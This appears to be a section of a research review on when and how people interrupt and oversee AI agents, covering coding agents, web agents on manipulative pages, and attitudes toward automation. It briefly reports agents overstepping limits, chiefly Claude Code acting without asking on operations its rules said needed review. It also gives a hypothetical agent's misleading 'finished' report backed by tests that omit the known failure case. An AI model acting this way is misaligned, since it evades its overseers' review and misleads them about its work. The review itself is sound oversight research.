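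Projects can write such rules down, but many don't. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports instruction files for agents in 53.5% of repositories, but a stated policy on agents' contributions in only 7 of 316. Agents also don't always follow written rules. Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code the rules of a cautious developer and had it complete two small tasks. A judge model classified 4 of the 11 operations as needing the developer's review, and Claude Code asked about two of those four. The test was tiny, and the researchers were comparing Claude Code with their own agent, but the result suggests that maintainers may still need to watch for breaches of their written rules.

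### A duplicated helper function

A helper function does a small routine job for other parts of a program. Suppose a shop's code has one called `canonical_address`. It puts an email address in lower case and removes everything from a plus sign up to the @, because ana@example.com and ana+1@example.com usually reach the same mailbox. The maintainers added the second rule after customers opened several accounts each to reuse a discount.

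A user asks an agent to build a page where customers earn a reward for referring friends who don't yet have an account. The agent needs to compare email addresses, doesn't find the existing helper, and writes its own. The new helper only changes capitals to lower case, so customers can refer themselves using a variant of their own email address.

| What the agent does | What a maintainer could notice | What a skilled newcomer could notice |
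|---|---|---|
| Searches for "normalize email" and finds nothing | The helper exists under another name | Little, unless they doubt the search |
| Says it will write a new function | The plan duplicates existing code | A shop probably has such a function already |
| Writes the function | It doesn't handle plus signs | The same, if they happen to know about plus signs |
| Writes tests, which all pass | The tests leave out the case that caused trouble before | The tests agree with the code |
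| Reports that the page is finished | The sign-up page and the new page follow different rules | The same, if they compare the two pages |

The maintainer can interrupt before the agent writes any code. The newcomer could too, but would have to search the codebase on a hunch, and may well not find the duplicate until the turn has ended. If nobody notices the duplicate, it becomes a silent defect.

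Familiarity could also prevent false alarms. Suppose the maintainers have decided to retire the helper `canonical_address`, so new code shouldn't use it. A careful newcomer who finds it but doesn't know about the decision might stop an agent that was right to avoid the helper. A maintainer returning from a long absence could make the same mistake.

Agents sometimes duplicate existing code. In the survey for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, one respondent complained that the agent "often wrote custom code for pre-existing functions in core libraries". Of the respondents who mentioned using agents on existing or legacy code, 17 considered them unsuitable for this and 3 suitable. The survey dates from 2025, and newer agents may search more thoroughly for existing code.

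### How closely developers watch

A maintainer can stop the duplicate early only by reading the plan or watching the agent work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Some became suspicious only when a run or conversation went on unusually long. One found that redirecting an agent that had gone off track didn't help it recover, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

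Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that these developers didn't need to watch closely because they gave agents small tasks. Many had already done much of their supervision by agreeing on a plan with the agent. A maintainer who names the right helper in the plan may prevent the agent from writing a duplicate, and then has no reason to interrupt.

A more recent survey suggests closer monitoring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, about a year after the Microsoft interviews, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Developers may have changed their habits over that year, but the survey and the interviews could also be compatible. A developer who glances at the screen every few minutes could report watching the output in the survey and still tell an interviewer that they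 rarely monitor the agent.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), which a newcomer can often recognise from their own request. Another reason, given by 35%, was that the agent was about to change files it shouldn't touch, which usually takes some knowledge of the project to recognise. One respondent reported spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions", which fits Anthropic's finding that users often interrupt to supply missing technical context. Wu and colleagues didn't compare developers by how well they knew the code.

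The field observations in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* come closer to a comparison. Researchers watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers had chosen. The nine working within their expertise all carefully reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, set the requirements and let the agent lead. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last developer, who was restructuring an unfamiliar codebase, wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the system worked.

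People doing unfamiliar work may therefore interrupt as readily as others, but for different reasons. They can object to a strange installation or a broken screen, but are likely to miss a duplicated helper function. This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups were very small and the researchers classed tasks by the developer's field of expertise rather than by knowledge of a particular codebase. Elsewhere in the paper, they also describe one of the nine as working outside their expertise.

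### Reviewing unfamiliar code

Newcomers to a codebase are still at a disadvantage if they let the agent finish and then check the result. In the Microsoft interviews, one developer described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level". They had struggled even to change a font size because they hadn't written the code themselves.

The developers adjusted their scrutiny to the project. One approved every line when the code belonged to a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Developers were also less strict when they lacked the knowledge to judge the code. One who was using an unfamiliar library said they usually had to trust the model. Another shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that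 the code "looked legit".

Such a reviewer may have low sensitivity, a high criterion because they lack firm grounds for objecting, or both. The interviews can't separate the two.

Many of the developers instead treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One said test results were easier to review than code, and another argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests fully covered what the product's designers wanted. That condition is hard to meet when the agent writes the tests. In the email example, the agent left plus signs out of its tests for the same reason it left them out of its code. A maintainer could add the missing case, but a newcomer wouldn't know it was missing.

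Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Some were presumably working on their own projects, so being a maintainer doesn't guarantee understanding the code one approves.

### Core and peripheral developers

The largest comparison of developers by project experience, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026), covers 9,427 pull requests made with coding agents in 1,391 public repositories, up to August 2025. It measures each developer's experience by the share of a project's past pull requests they had written or reviewed. It counts the top fifth as core developers and the rest as peripheral.

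| | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| Median review comments per pull request | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Accepted pull requests that a developer had modified | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any automatic checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core developers were thus somewhat more likely to question or change the agent's work. In one case, a reviewer asked for `GetIncludedPlatforms` instead of `GetAllPlatforms` throughout a file, a correction that depends on knowing what the project already contains. Core developers proposed a different solution in 18.2% of their comments, but the mix of comments didn't differ significantly between the groups.

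These figures measure objections to finished work. They don't show when anyone interrupted an agent, or whether the objections were right. The groups also used agents differently, with core developers giving them more testing and documentation work and less bug fixing. Some projects may have had no automatic checks to run. The results could mean that familiarity helps people find problems, or that core developers feel more responsible for the project.

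### METR's trial with maintainers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured working time, but it is sometimes relevant to arguments about familiarity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. It randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

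The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. The developers also reported that the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their repositories. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between groups of tasks, so the result by familiarity is tentative.

The overall slowdown is probably out of date. In a later experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that 10 developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The difference between the two groups can't be attributed to familiarity, because the new recruits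 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

Even a precise estimate of time would reveal little about interruptions, because a task can take equally long whether or not someone interrupts the agent. For example, one maintainer might stop the agent after two minutes, when it says it will add a duplicate helper function, and the corrected run might take six more. Another might let the agent finish in six minutes and then take two to replace the duplicate, for the same total of eight minutes.

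The greater slowdown on familiar tasks could also arise without any difference in supervision, because people work faster on their own when they know the task well. If a familiar task takes 45 minutes by hand and 60 minutes with an agent, the developer takes a third longer with the agent. If a less familiar task takes 80 minutes by hand and the same 60 minutes with an agent, the developer saves a quarter of the time.

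Time is even harder to interpret when people run several agents at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also notes. Some developers in the later experiment worked on an unrelated task while they waited, and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken.

The screen recordings from the original trial may still contain useful evidence about interruptions. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of them using broad categories, which include waiting for the AI and reviewing its output but not interrupting it. A researcher could review the recordings, mark each time a developer stopped the AI, and compare each developer's more and less familiar tasks.

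### Losing familiarity

Maintainers learn a codebase largely by writing and repairing it, so they may lose that knowledge if agents do the work. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer scientist Peter Naur's 1985 argument that programmers build a theory of a system by working on it. If a developer accepts changes without working out how they fit, that theory may no longer match the program.

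Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users, nearly all of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Twelve worried that their own understanding of the codebase was eroding, and 13 that subtle bugs would pass review. The survey measured how common these worries were in a small group, not how much anyone had forgotten.

Chou and colleagues directly tested how well 16 developers understood features they had just added using an agent. Each developer made three successive additions to a program that turns plain text into web pages. Half could see a live map of the project's parts as well as the chat, and the others had only the chat. All 48 attempts passed their tests within the time limit. The developers then answered questions about the new features with the project still open. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it.

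People can therefore add working features to a codebase without learning much about it, so passing tests are poor evidence of learning. The tasks may have made this especially easy, because participants could paste the whole task description into the agent. A language model marked the answers, and no human checked the marking.

The group without the map also slowed down, taking a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 0.4 minutes for the group with it. Poor understanding of the earlier changes may have held them back, but chance is also a plausible explanation, because each group had only eight people and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. The study lasted a single session, so it shows how little familiarity people gained but can't show whether maintainers lose the familiarity they already have.

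Agents might also help people learn a codebase. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 54% of developers used agents to explore unfamiliar code or technologies. The nine developers in the field observations read every change, and someone who does that may keep up with a project without writing much of it.

If familiarity declines, it will probably do so unevenly. A maintainer might still stop an agent that breaks a ten-year-old convention, but supervise work on code that an agent wrote last month much as a newcomer would. Researchers would need to measure familiarity separately for each part of a codebase. A count of a person's past contributions would also be less useful, because an agent may have written many of them. Cynthia and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including only developers who had contributed before coding agents became available.

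### A comparison of familiar and unfamiliar repositories

No published study appears to have compared how people interrupt agents in familiar and unfamiliar repositories. The SWE-chat logs could be used for this because they come from public projects with a recorded history. For each session, a researcher could estimate how much of the relevant code the user had previously written or reviewed, then compare the same user's interruptions across sessions. This would show whether users tend to interrupt more when they know the code better, but not whether the interruptions were warranted.

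An experiment could also measure timing and accuracy. Researchers would recruit the maintainers of two similar projects, show everyone the same recorded agent runs from both, and let them stop each run when they chose, as in the robot experiment. Each person would be a maintainer of one project and a newcomer to the other, which would separate familiarity from programming skill, tool experience and general caution. The runs would need to include sound work as well as planted errors.

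| Recorded run | Expected difference if familiarity helps |
|---|---|
| The agent duplicates an existing helper | Maintainers stop it more often and sooner |
| The agent makes a logic error that any good programmer could see | Little or none |
| The agent correctly preserves an odd design | Newcomers raise more false alarms |
| The agent makes an ordinary, correct change | Little or none |

The researchers could calculate d′ and c for each person in each project, and measure the delay between the step where the error began and the interruption. If maintainers had an equally large advantage on ordinary logic errors, the likelier explanation would be that people pay closer attention to code they are responsible for.

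## Differences between users on web tasks

People differ in how they interrupt web agents, even on tasks like shopping, where there is no codebase to know or code to read. The most detailed record of these differences is CowCorpus, a dataset Guo and colleagues built from their 20 participants' sessions with a web agent. It covers 400 tasks, 20 per person, and logs every point at which a participant took control. The dataset shows how often and where in the task people stepped in, but not whether they were right to. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether expertise predicted these differences.

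All participants did the same ten standard tasks, such as searching a job site for nutritionist jobs in Ohio, plus ten they chose themselves, such as buying a sweater or drafting a post. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, inside a browser extension. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes how the extension highlights the agent's next action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. This falls between manual approval and auto-approve, because the user sees each action in advance but doesn't have to approve it.

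### Four measures of taking control

Guo and colleagues count each unbroken stretch of human actions as one intervention and describe each user with four measures. Suppose a user asks the agent to book a train ticket, which takes 12 actions. The agent does the first four, the user picks the date and time (actions 5 and 6), the agent does the next four, and the user chooses a seat and pays (actions 11 and 12).

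| Measure | Calculation | Result for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions ÷ all actions | 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17 |
| Intensity | Human actions ÷ agent actions | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 |
| Position | Average place of the human actions ÷ length of the task | 8.5 ÷ 12 = 0.71 |
| Handback rate | Interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ all interventions | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |

For a real user, the researchers combined the counts from all of that person's tasks.

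The position measure is easy to misread because it averages every human action, including those long after the user first stepped in. A second user who took over at action 5 and did everything else alone would also have a position of 0.71. Both users first stepped in a third of the way through. Anyone who takes control once and keeps it will have a position above 0.5, even if they take over at the first action.

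### Four styles

Guo and colleagues used the four measures to sort participants into groups with similar behaviour.

| Style | How often users step in | When they act | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | They usually finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | They sometimes hand control back |
| Hands-off | Rarely | – | The agent completes most tasks alone |
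| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They nearly always hand control back |

These descriptions distinguish collaborative users, who step in to redirect the agent, from takeover users, who have probably given up on it. But takeover users may appear to step in late partly because they keep control until the end, which raises their position score regardless of when they stepped in.

### Whether the styles are personal traits

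K-means clustering, the method used to sort users, always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for. Guo and colleagues chose four and give no reason for that number. They report that users differ mostly in how often they intervene and how often they hand control back. K-means would also have divided twenty people spread evenly across those two measures into four groups, and someone near a boundary could change groups after a few different tasks.

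Some groups must also be very small, since the average is five people. The takeover group's data contain 131 steps, only 11 of which have an intervention. An average participant's 20 tasks come to about 157 steps, so either the group is roughly one person or the 131 steps are only part of its data.

Guo and colleagues call the groups "stable" and the patterns consistent across tasks, but they report no statistic for either claim. They could check both with their existing data by calculating each person's measures separately for the standard and self-chosen tasks and seeing whether the same people score high on both.

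Behaviour probably also depends on the situation, so the same person could leave an agent alone when busy and collaborate with it later that day. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a study of people sharing a creative workspace with an agent, found that users left the agent alone when their own work needed full concentration, but stayed available to watch and step in when they had nothing else to do. Users who weren't sure how to intervene stopped the agent altogether.

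How much people intervene also depends on the agent. In a small trial, three of CowPilot's developers supervised 27 web tasks with two different models. With GPT-4o, they took an average of 1.14 steps per task themselves, and the agent took 6.36. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, they took 4.15 and the agent took 4.77. Their intensity therefore rose from 0.18 to 0.87, although the people and tasks were the same. Stepping in raised the success rate from 48% to 95% with GPT-4o and from 4% to 81% with Llama. Many of CowCorpus's hands-on users might be classed as hands-off if they used today's much stronger agents.

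If the styles were lasting traits, knowing a user's style should help predict when that user will next step in. Guo and colleagues first trained a general model on all the users except the hands-off group, who had almost no interventions to predict. The published rates imply a test set of 251 steps, 37 of them with an intervention. The best general model predicted 16 interventions, was right about 8, and missed the other 29. Predicting no intervention at every step would have been just as accurate (85.3%).

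The researchers then trained a separate model for each of the other three styles. The hands-on and collaborative models were each best at predicting their own groups, but the hands-on model beat the takeover model on takeover users. This comparison doesn't show that style improves prediction, because it doesn't include the general model. The researchers also seem to have assigned styles using all of each person's tasks, including those later used for testing. If so, the style labels already contained some information about the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

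Four of the 20 participants volunteered to come back and try an agent that asked for their input when the model for their style expected them to step in. On average, they rated it 26.5% higher than the original agent. This is weak evidence because the group was so small and knew they were trying a new version. They also didn't try an agent guided by the general model. Developers also vary widely in how much autonomy they give coding agents, and it is just as hard to separate their habits from the work they are doing.

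### What CowCorpus records about its participants

The participants were all aged 20 to 30, and 18 of them used AI a few times a day. Of the 19 who rated their familiarity with agents on a scale from 1 to 7, 14 chose 5 or more. The published background table doesn't include programming skill or knowledge of the tasks' subjects.

Guo and colleagues do not relate the familiarity ratings to the four measures or styles, so CowCorpus provides no evidence on whether experienced and inexperienced users differ in how often or when they interrupt web agents. With only 19 people, such a test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more.

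### Standard and self-chosen tasks

Participants intervened more heavily on standard tasks (21.63%) than on tasks they had chosen (16.06%). Guo and colleagues call these figures the percentage of actions taken by humans, but they seem closer to the intensity measure (human actions divided by agent actions), judging by the average step counts. Those averages also work out to about 500 human actions across the dataset, while the paper gives a total of 1,476, which would put intensity at 54%. The size of the gap between the two kinds of task is therefore uncertain.

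People stepped in less on tasks they chose themselves, but familiarity may not be the reason. The self-chosen tasks were also shorter, averaging 7.0 steps compared with 8.7, and 58% of them were simple searches for information. People could pick websites and requests they expected the agent to handle. Some tested the agent, for example by having it put a maths problem to another company's chatbot, which has little to do with familiarity.

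The standard tasks were harder to care about. One was to find parking for limousines in California City with a military discount and free wi-fi. A participant without a limousine can check the result against the instructions but has no preferences of their own for the agent to violate. This should lead to fewer interventions on standard tasks, but participants intervened more on them, so any such effect must have been smaller than the effects of difficulty and length.

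Participants could also attempt each task up to three times and choose which run to submit. If they tended to submit the smoothest run, the data omit some of the attempts in which they intervened most.

In a fairer comparison, each participant would supervise the agent on a task they had written and on one written by someone else. Each task would have the same wording, website and agent for both people, so any difference between its author and the other person would come from what the author knows about the task or how much they care about it.

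### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

CowCorpus can't show how often supervisors miss something, because nobody planted anything for them to find. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock shopping, social media and video websites and planted one dark pattern in each. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. One site silently added an extra product to the cart, and another hid a data-sharing clause deep in its terms and conditions.

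The 22 participants didn't know what the study was about. Each did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it run to approve Operator's actions, or skip it to show that they disagreed. The researchers recorded whether each participant avoided the manipulation, but didn't analyse how quickly they objected.

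Supervisors did better in ten of the 16 tasks, equally well in four and worse in two. Tang and colleagues report that supervisors did better in 14 tasks, but they count the four ties, in which everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so a difference of one or two people could change which condition did better.

Much of the improvement may have come from Operator. In the researchers' earlier tests without supervision, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and paused to ask the user in the other five. Averaging the published rates for each of these two sets of tasks changes the estimate of how much the supervisors contributed.

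| Average share of participants who avoided the manipulation | Working alone | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks where Operator had avoided it unaided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 tasks where Operator had paused to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 tasks | 72% | 85% |

If the recordings showed the same behaviour as the earlier test, supervisors could succeed in the first 11 tasks by doing nothing, and their judgment mattered mainly in the other five. In those five, they fell for the manipulation nearly half the time. Only a third noticed and rejected the hidden clause about data sharing. When a site wrongly implied that people had to register before commenting, 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone.

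Supervisors tended to look only where the agent looked. Several inspected the product it had selected and ignored the rest of the page, and two looked only at the tab it had opened. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realised they might be too small. Supervisors reported no manipulation after 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Part of that difference is expected, because an agent that avoids a manipulative product gives its supervisor less reason to notice it.

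The display made supervision harder. It showed the agent's written plan beside the live page, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product.

When supervisors objected, they usually did so at the first unexpected behaviour, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, which fits the idea that people rely on visible signs of trouble. They often ended the task at that point, and so avoided some manipulations without recognising them. This caution had no downside in the study because, as in the robot experiment, there were no sound runs on which to count false alarms, and in three tasks the only way to succeed was to skip the task. The avoidance rates therefore can't show whether supervisors had become better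 at recognising manipulation or just quicker to object.

The participants ranged in age from 20 to 59, and all but one had at least a bachelor's degree. Tang and colleagues recorded age, gender and education but don't break down their results by any of them. They don't report participants' technical skill or previous experience with agents, so this study also can't show who makes a better supervisor.

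### Preferences as a kind of expertise

Technical skill probably matters less on web tasks because much of what users need to check is on the screen in ordinary language. They don't need technical training to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong date. Technical skill also doesn't help them judge whether a hotel is too far from the station or a sweater is the wrong green, because that depends on what they want.

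Preference knowledge, or what people know about their own wishes and circumstances, works much like domain expertise. The accountant in Anthropic's example could catch a mistake because she knew a rule that the agent didn't. The same was true of the participants who stepped in when the agent chose the wrong toothpaste, although they had made the rule themselves. On such a task, every user knows the rules best, even one who has never used an agent before.

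Preferences also seem to have protected people from manipulation. Tang and colleagues coded the reasons people working alone gave for avoiding dark patterns. Personal preference, such as liking a certain brand, came up 47 times, compared with 22 for recognising the website's deceptive intent. Shoppers who already know which product they want have little reason to look at one promoted with a countdown timer.

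However, people's preferences make accuracy harder to score. In several of these tasks, participants passed only if they bought a product that didn't have the manipulative label. Someone who bought the paper plates marked "300+ bought in past month" because they were the right size would have been counted as manipulated by the label. To score such choices properly, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted before showing them the page.

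People often work out what they want from a web task as they go, whereas an accountant's rules don't usually change because she has seen the spreadsheet. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web agent. Several changed the goal after seeing some of the results, for example by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. One accepted five tuna recipes although there were six, because five was "probably good enough". *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, treats changes of goal as a normal reason to interrupt.

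Knowing their own preferences helps users only if they can see the agent's choices. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. All 12 participants were familiar with agents, yet 10 of their answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. People know where they live, but only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

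In a later study with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements for users to check. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy was about the same, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The tasks were factual questions with fixed answers, so the study didn't test whether such a list helps people notice that an agent has ignored their preferences.

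Users also need to know how websites work to notice some errors on the web, and experience can mislead them. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study accepted the unnecessary registration because they had come to expect it from other sites. They knew whether they wanted an account but didn't realise they had a choice.

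## General attitudes toward automation

Besides knowledge and preferences, a person's attitude toward automation may affect when they interrupt an AI agent. Psychologists were measuring such attitudes by the early 1990s, as pilots did more monitoring of automated systems. Researchers who study AI agents have adapted some of the psychologists' questionnaires. Their studies measure attitudes directly but almost never record when people interrupt an agent. Only one measured people's propensity to trust, their overrides of an agent and the accuracy of their judgments together.

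### Five attitudes and how researchers measure them

Unlike propensity to trust, trust in a particular agent develops through use. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), participants read the history of a simulated week with an AI assistant. When the assistant respected their preferences about how independently it should act, then ignored them, then respected them again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. A person's general propensity to trust should not change so quickly.

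Complacency potential is a tendency to monitor automation too little. It can occur without much trust, since a busy person may neglect a system they doubt. Tolerance for risk is separate from both trust and complacency, because a user may expect an agent to fail sometimes and not mind. The wish for control is a desire to make decisions oneself, however competent the agent is. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, participants compared assistants that produced equally good work and chose the one that respected their preferred level of involvement in 88.3% of comparisons. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) also describes wide variation in how involved people wanted to be, with some treating agents as partners in thinking and others as tools for carrying out orders.

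In the table below, the statements on propensity and complacency come from *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019). The statement on trust in a particular agent comes from *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), the rating of risk tolerance from *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), and the statement on control from *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026).

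| Attitude | What people rate | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" | Higher criterion |
| Trust in a particular agent | "I can trust this AI agent" | Higher criterion with that agent |
| Complacency potential | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" | Less attention, so lower sensitivity |
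| Tolerance for risk | Their own risk tolerance, from 1 to 5 | Higher criterion |
| Wish for control | "Prefer to approve important actions" | Lower criterion, and some interruptions unrelated to errors |

The effects in the last column are predictions from signal detection theory, and two of them could be incomplete. Besides having a higher criterion, people who trust an agent may watch it less, which would lower their sensitivity, while people who want control may watch it more.

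### Inattention can look like caution

Attention affects sensitivity because users can't react to evidence they haven't seen. Suppose user A from the earlier example, who interrupts 80% of turns with a deviation and 5% of sound turns, starts answering email and looks at only half of the turns. Both rates halve, to 40% and 2.5%, so A's d′ falls from 2.49 to 1.71 and c rises from 0.40 to 1.11. A appears less perceptive and more reluctant to step in, but still judges every turn they look at exactly as before.

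Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed automation failures spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed the automated task. Researchers therefore need to record where people look as well as when they interrupt.

### How well complacency scales predict monitoring

The idea of complacency potential comes from research on aircraft automation. In *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993), 24 non-pilots did simulated flight tasks. They handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. They caught fewer of these missed malfunctions when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Among participants with high complacency potential, people with higher scores tended to catch fewer (r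 = −.42).

Singh and colleagues called the relationship modest, but it is also very uncertain. If about half of the 24 participants counted as high scorers, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −.80 and .20. A detection rate alone also can't distinguish low sensitivity (trouble telling signal from noise) from a high criterion (needing strong evidence before responding).

Workload probably matters more than attitude. In an experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite simple practice. If this holds for AI agents, experienced users who work on something else while an agent runs will miss errors they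 would have caught by watching.

Developers often divide their attention this way. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were also somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand (ρ = .24).

Merritt and colleagues tested how well several attitudes predicted monitoring in a much larger sample of 475 online workers. Participants imagined being very busy and said how often they would check on automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. A negative correlation means that people who scored higher on an attitude said they would monitor less.

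| Attitude | Correlation with intended monitoring |
|---|---|
| Belief that monitoring is unnecessary | −.38 |
| Expectation that automation performs almost perfectly | −.25 |
| Propensity to trust | −.15 |
| Complacency potential, 1993 scale | −.08 (not significant) |
| Willingness to use automation to reduce workload | −.07 (not significant) |

The strongest predictor nearly restates the outcome, since people who consider monitoring a waste of time naturally say they would do less of it. Propensity to trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation, and its effect was no longer significant after adjusting for the other existing scales. The 1993 scale may have done badly partly because it is dated. For example, one of its statements is about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank teller. Merritt and colleagues could also obtain only 12 of its 16 statements.

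These weak correlations are based on what people said they would do in hypothetical situations. Correlations with actual monitoring could be weaker, because people don't always act as they predict, or stronger, because a few questions about such situations measure behaviour poorly.

### Propensity to trust and overriding an agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether trusting people intervene less. In the study, 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Random assignment determined whether each participant could edit the plan, supervise the actions, do both or do neither.

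The 124 people who supervised actions could approve each one, give feedback on it or replace it with their own. The assistant waited for their decision before acting, so their interventions were more like refusals at an approval prompt than interruptions of a working agent. Nearly all (114) intervened at least once. Together, the 124 people replaced actions 445 times and gave feedback 91 times before an action ran, about four interventions per person.

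He and colleagues report how propensity to trust related to other outcomes across all 248 participants, but not whether people with a higher propensity intervened less.

| Outcome | Correlation with propensity to trust |
|---|---|
| Trust in this assistant | .70 |
| Average perceived risk of the tasks | −.36 |
| Judging correctly whether the assistant's actions had succeeded | −.17 |
| Judging correctly whether a plan was sound | .04 (not significant) |
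| Achieving a correct result | .01 (not significant) |

The correlation of .70 is probably inflated, because participants answered the questions about general trust after using the assistant, in the same questionnaire as the questions about the assistant itself. Participants who had just watched it succeed may have reported more trust in automation in general.

More trusting people were slightly worse at judging whether the assistant had succeeded, but this could be entirely because they had a higher criterion, meaning that they needed stronger evidence before objecting to a result. Suppose half of the results are wrong and two people are equally good at telling right results from wrong ones, with a d′ of 1. The person with a criterion of 0.3 judges 68% of results correctly. The more trusting person, with a criterion of 1.0, judges 62% correctly because they object to too few results.

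The result for plans provides little evidence about the effect of propensity, because participants could hardly tell sound plans from flawed ones. People who had no chance to edit the plans distrusted about 13% of both the flawed and the sound ones, for a d′ of about 0 and a c of about 1.1. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so anyone who couldn't tell the two kinds apart would be right about half the time, however trusting or suspicious they were. The task was also a little unfair, since participants had to say whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, and some flawed plans often did.

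The lack of a relationship between attitudes and correct results is also hard to interpret. A quarter of the participants could change neither the plan nor the actions, so their attitudes could not have affected the result. Among the others, intervening helped on some tasks and did harm on others. In the task about a trip to Japan, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and supervising its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and the success rate fell from about 92% to 78% when people could edit the plan. A trusting person who left everything alone would have done worse on the trip and better on the alarm, and the two effects could cancel out.

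A more direct test would correlate propensity to trust with how many times each of the 124 people who supervised actions intervened. That group is large enough to reliably detect a correlation of about .25. To measure accuracy as well, researchers would need to count each person's overrides of correct and incorrect actions separately.

### The autonomy that developers accept and grant

Surveys of developers have larger samples, but they measure how much autonomy people give an agent, not how they supervise it. Choudhuri and colleagues asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work. Language models sorted the written answers into five levels of autonomy, from no AI involvement to full automation.

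Developers with more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy from AI. Each standard deviation increase in risk tolerance raised the odds of letting AI make decisions without prior approval by 46%. Overall, 26% of answers allowed this, and a 46% increase in the odds would raise that chance to 34%. Experience with AI raised the odds by 29%, while years in software engineering and enthusiasm for technology had no clear effect.

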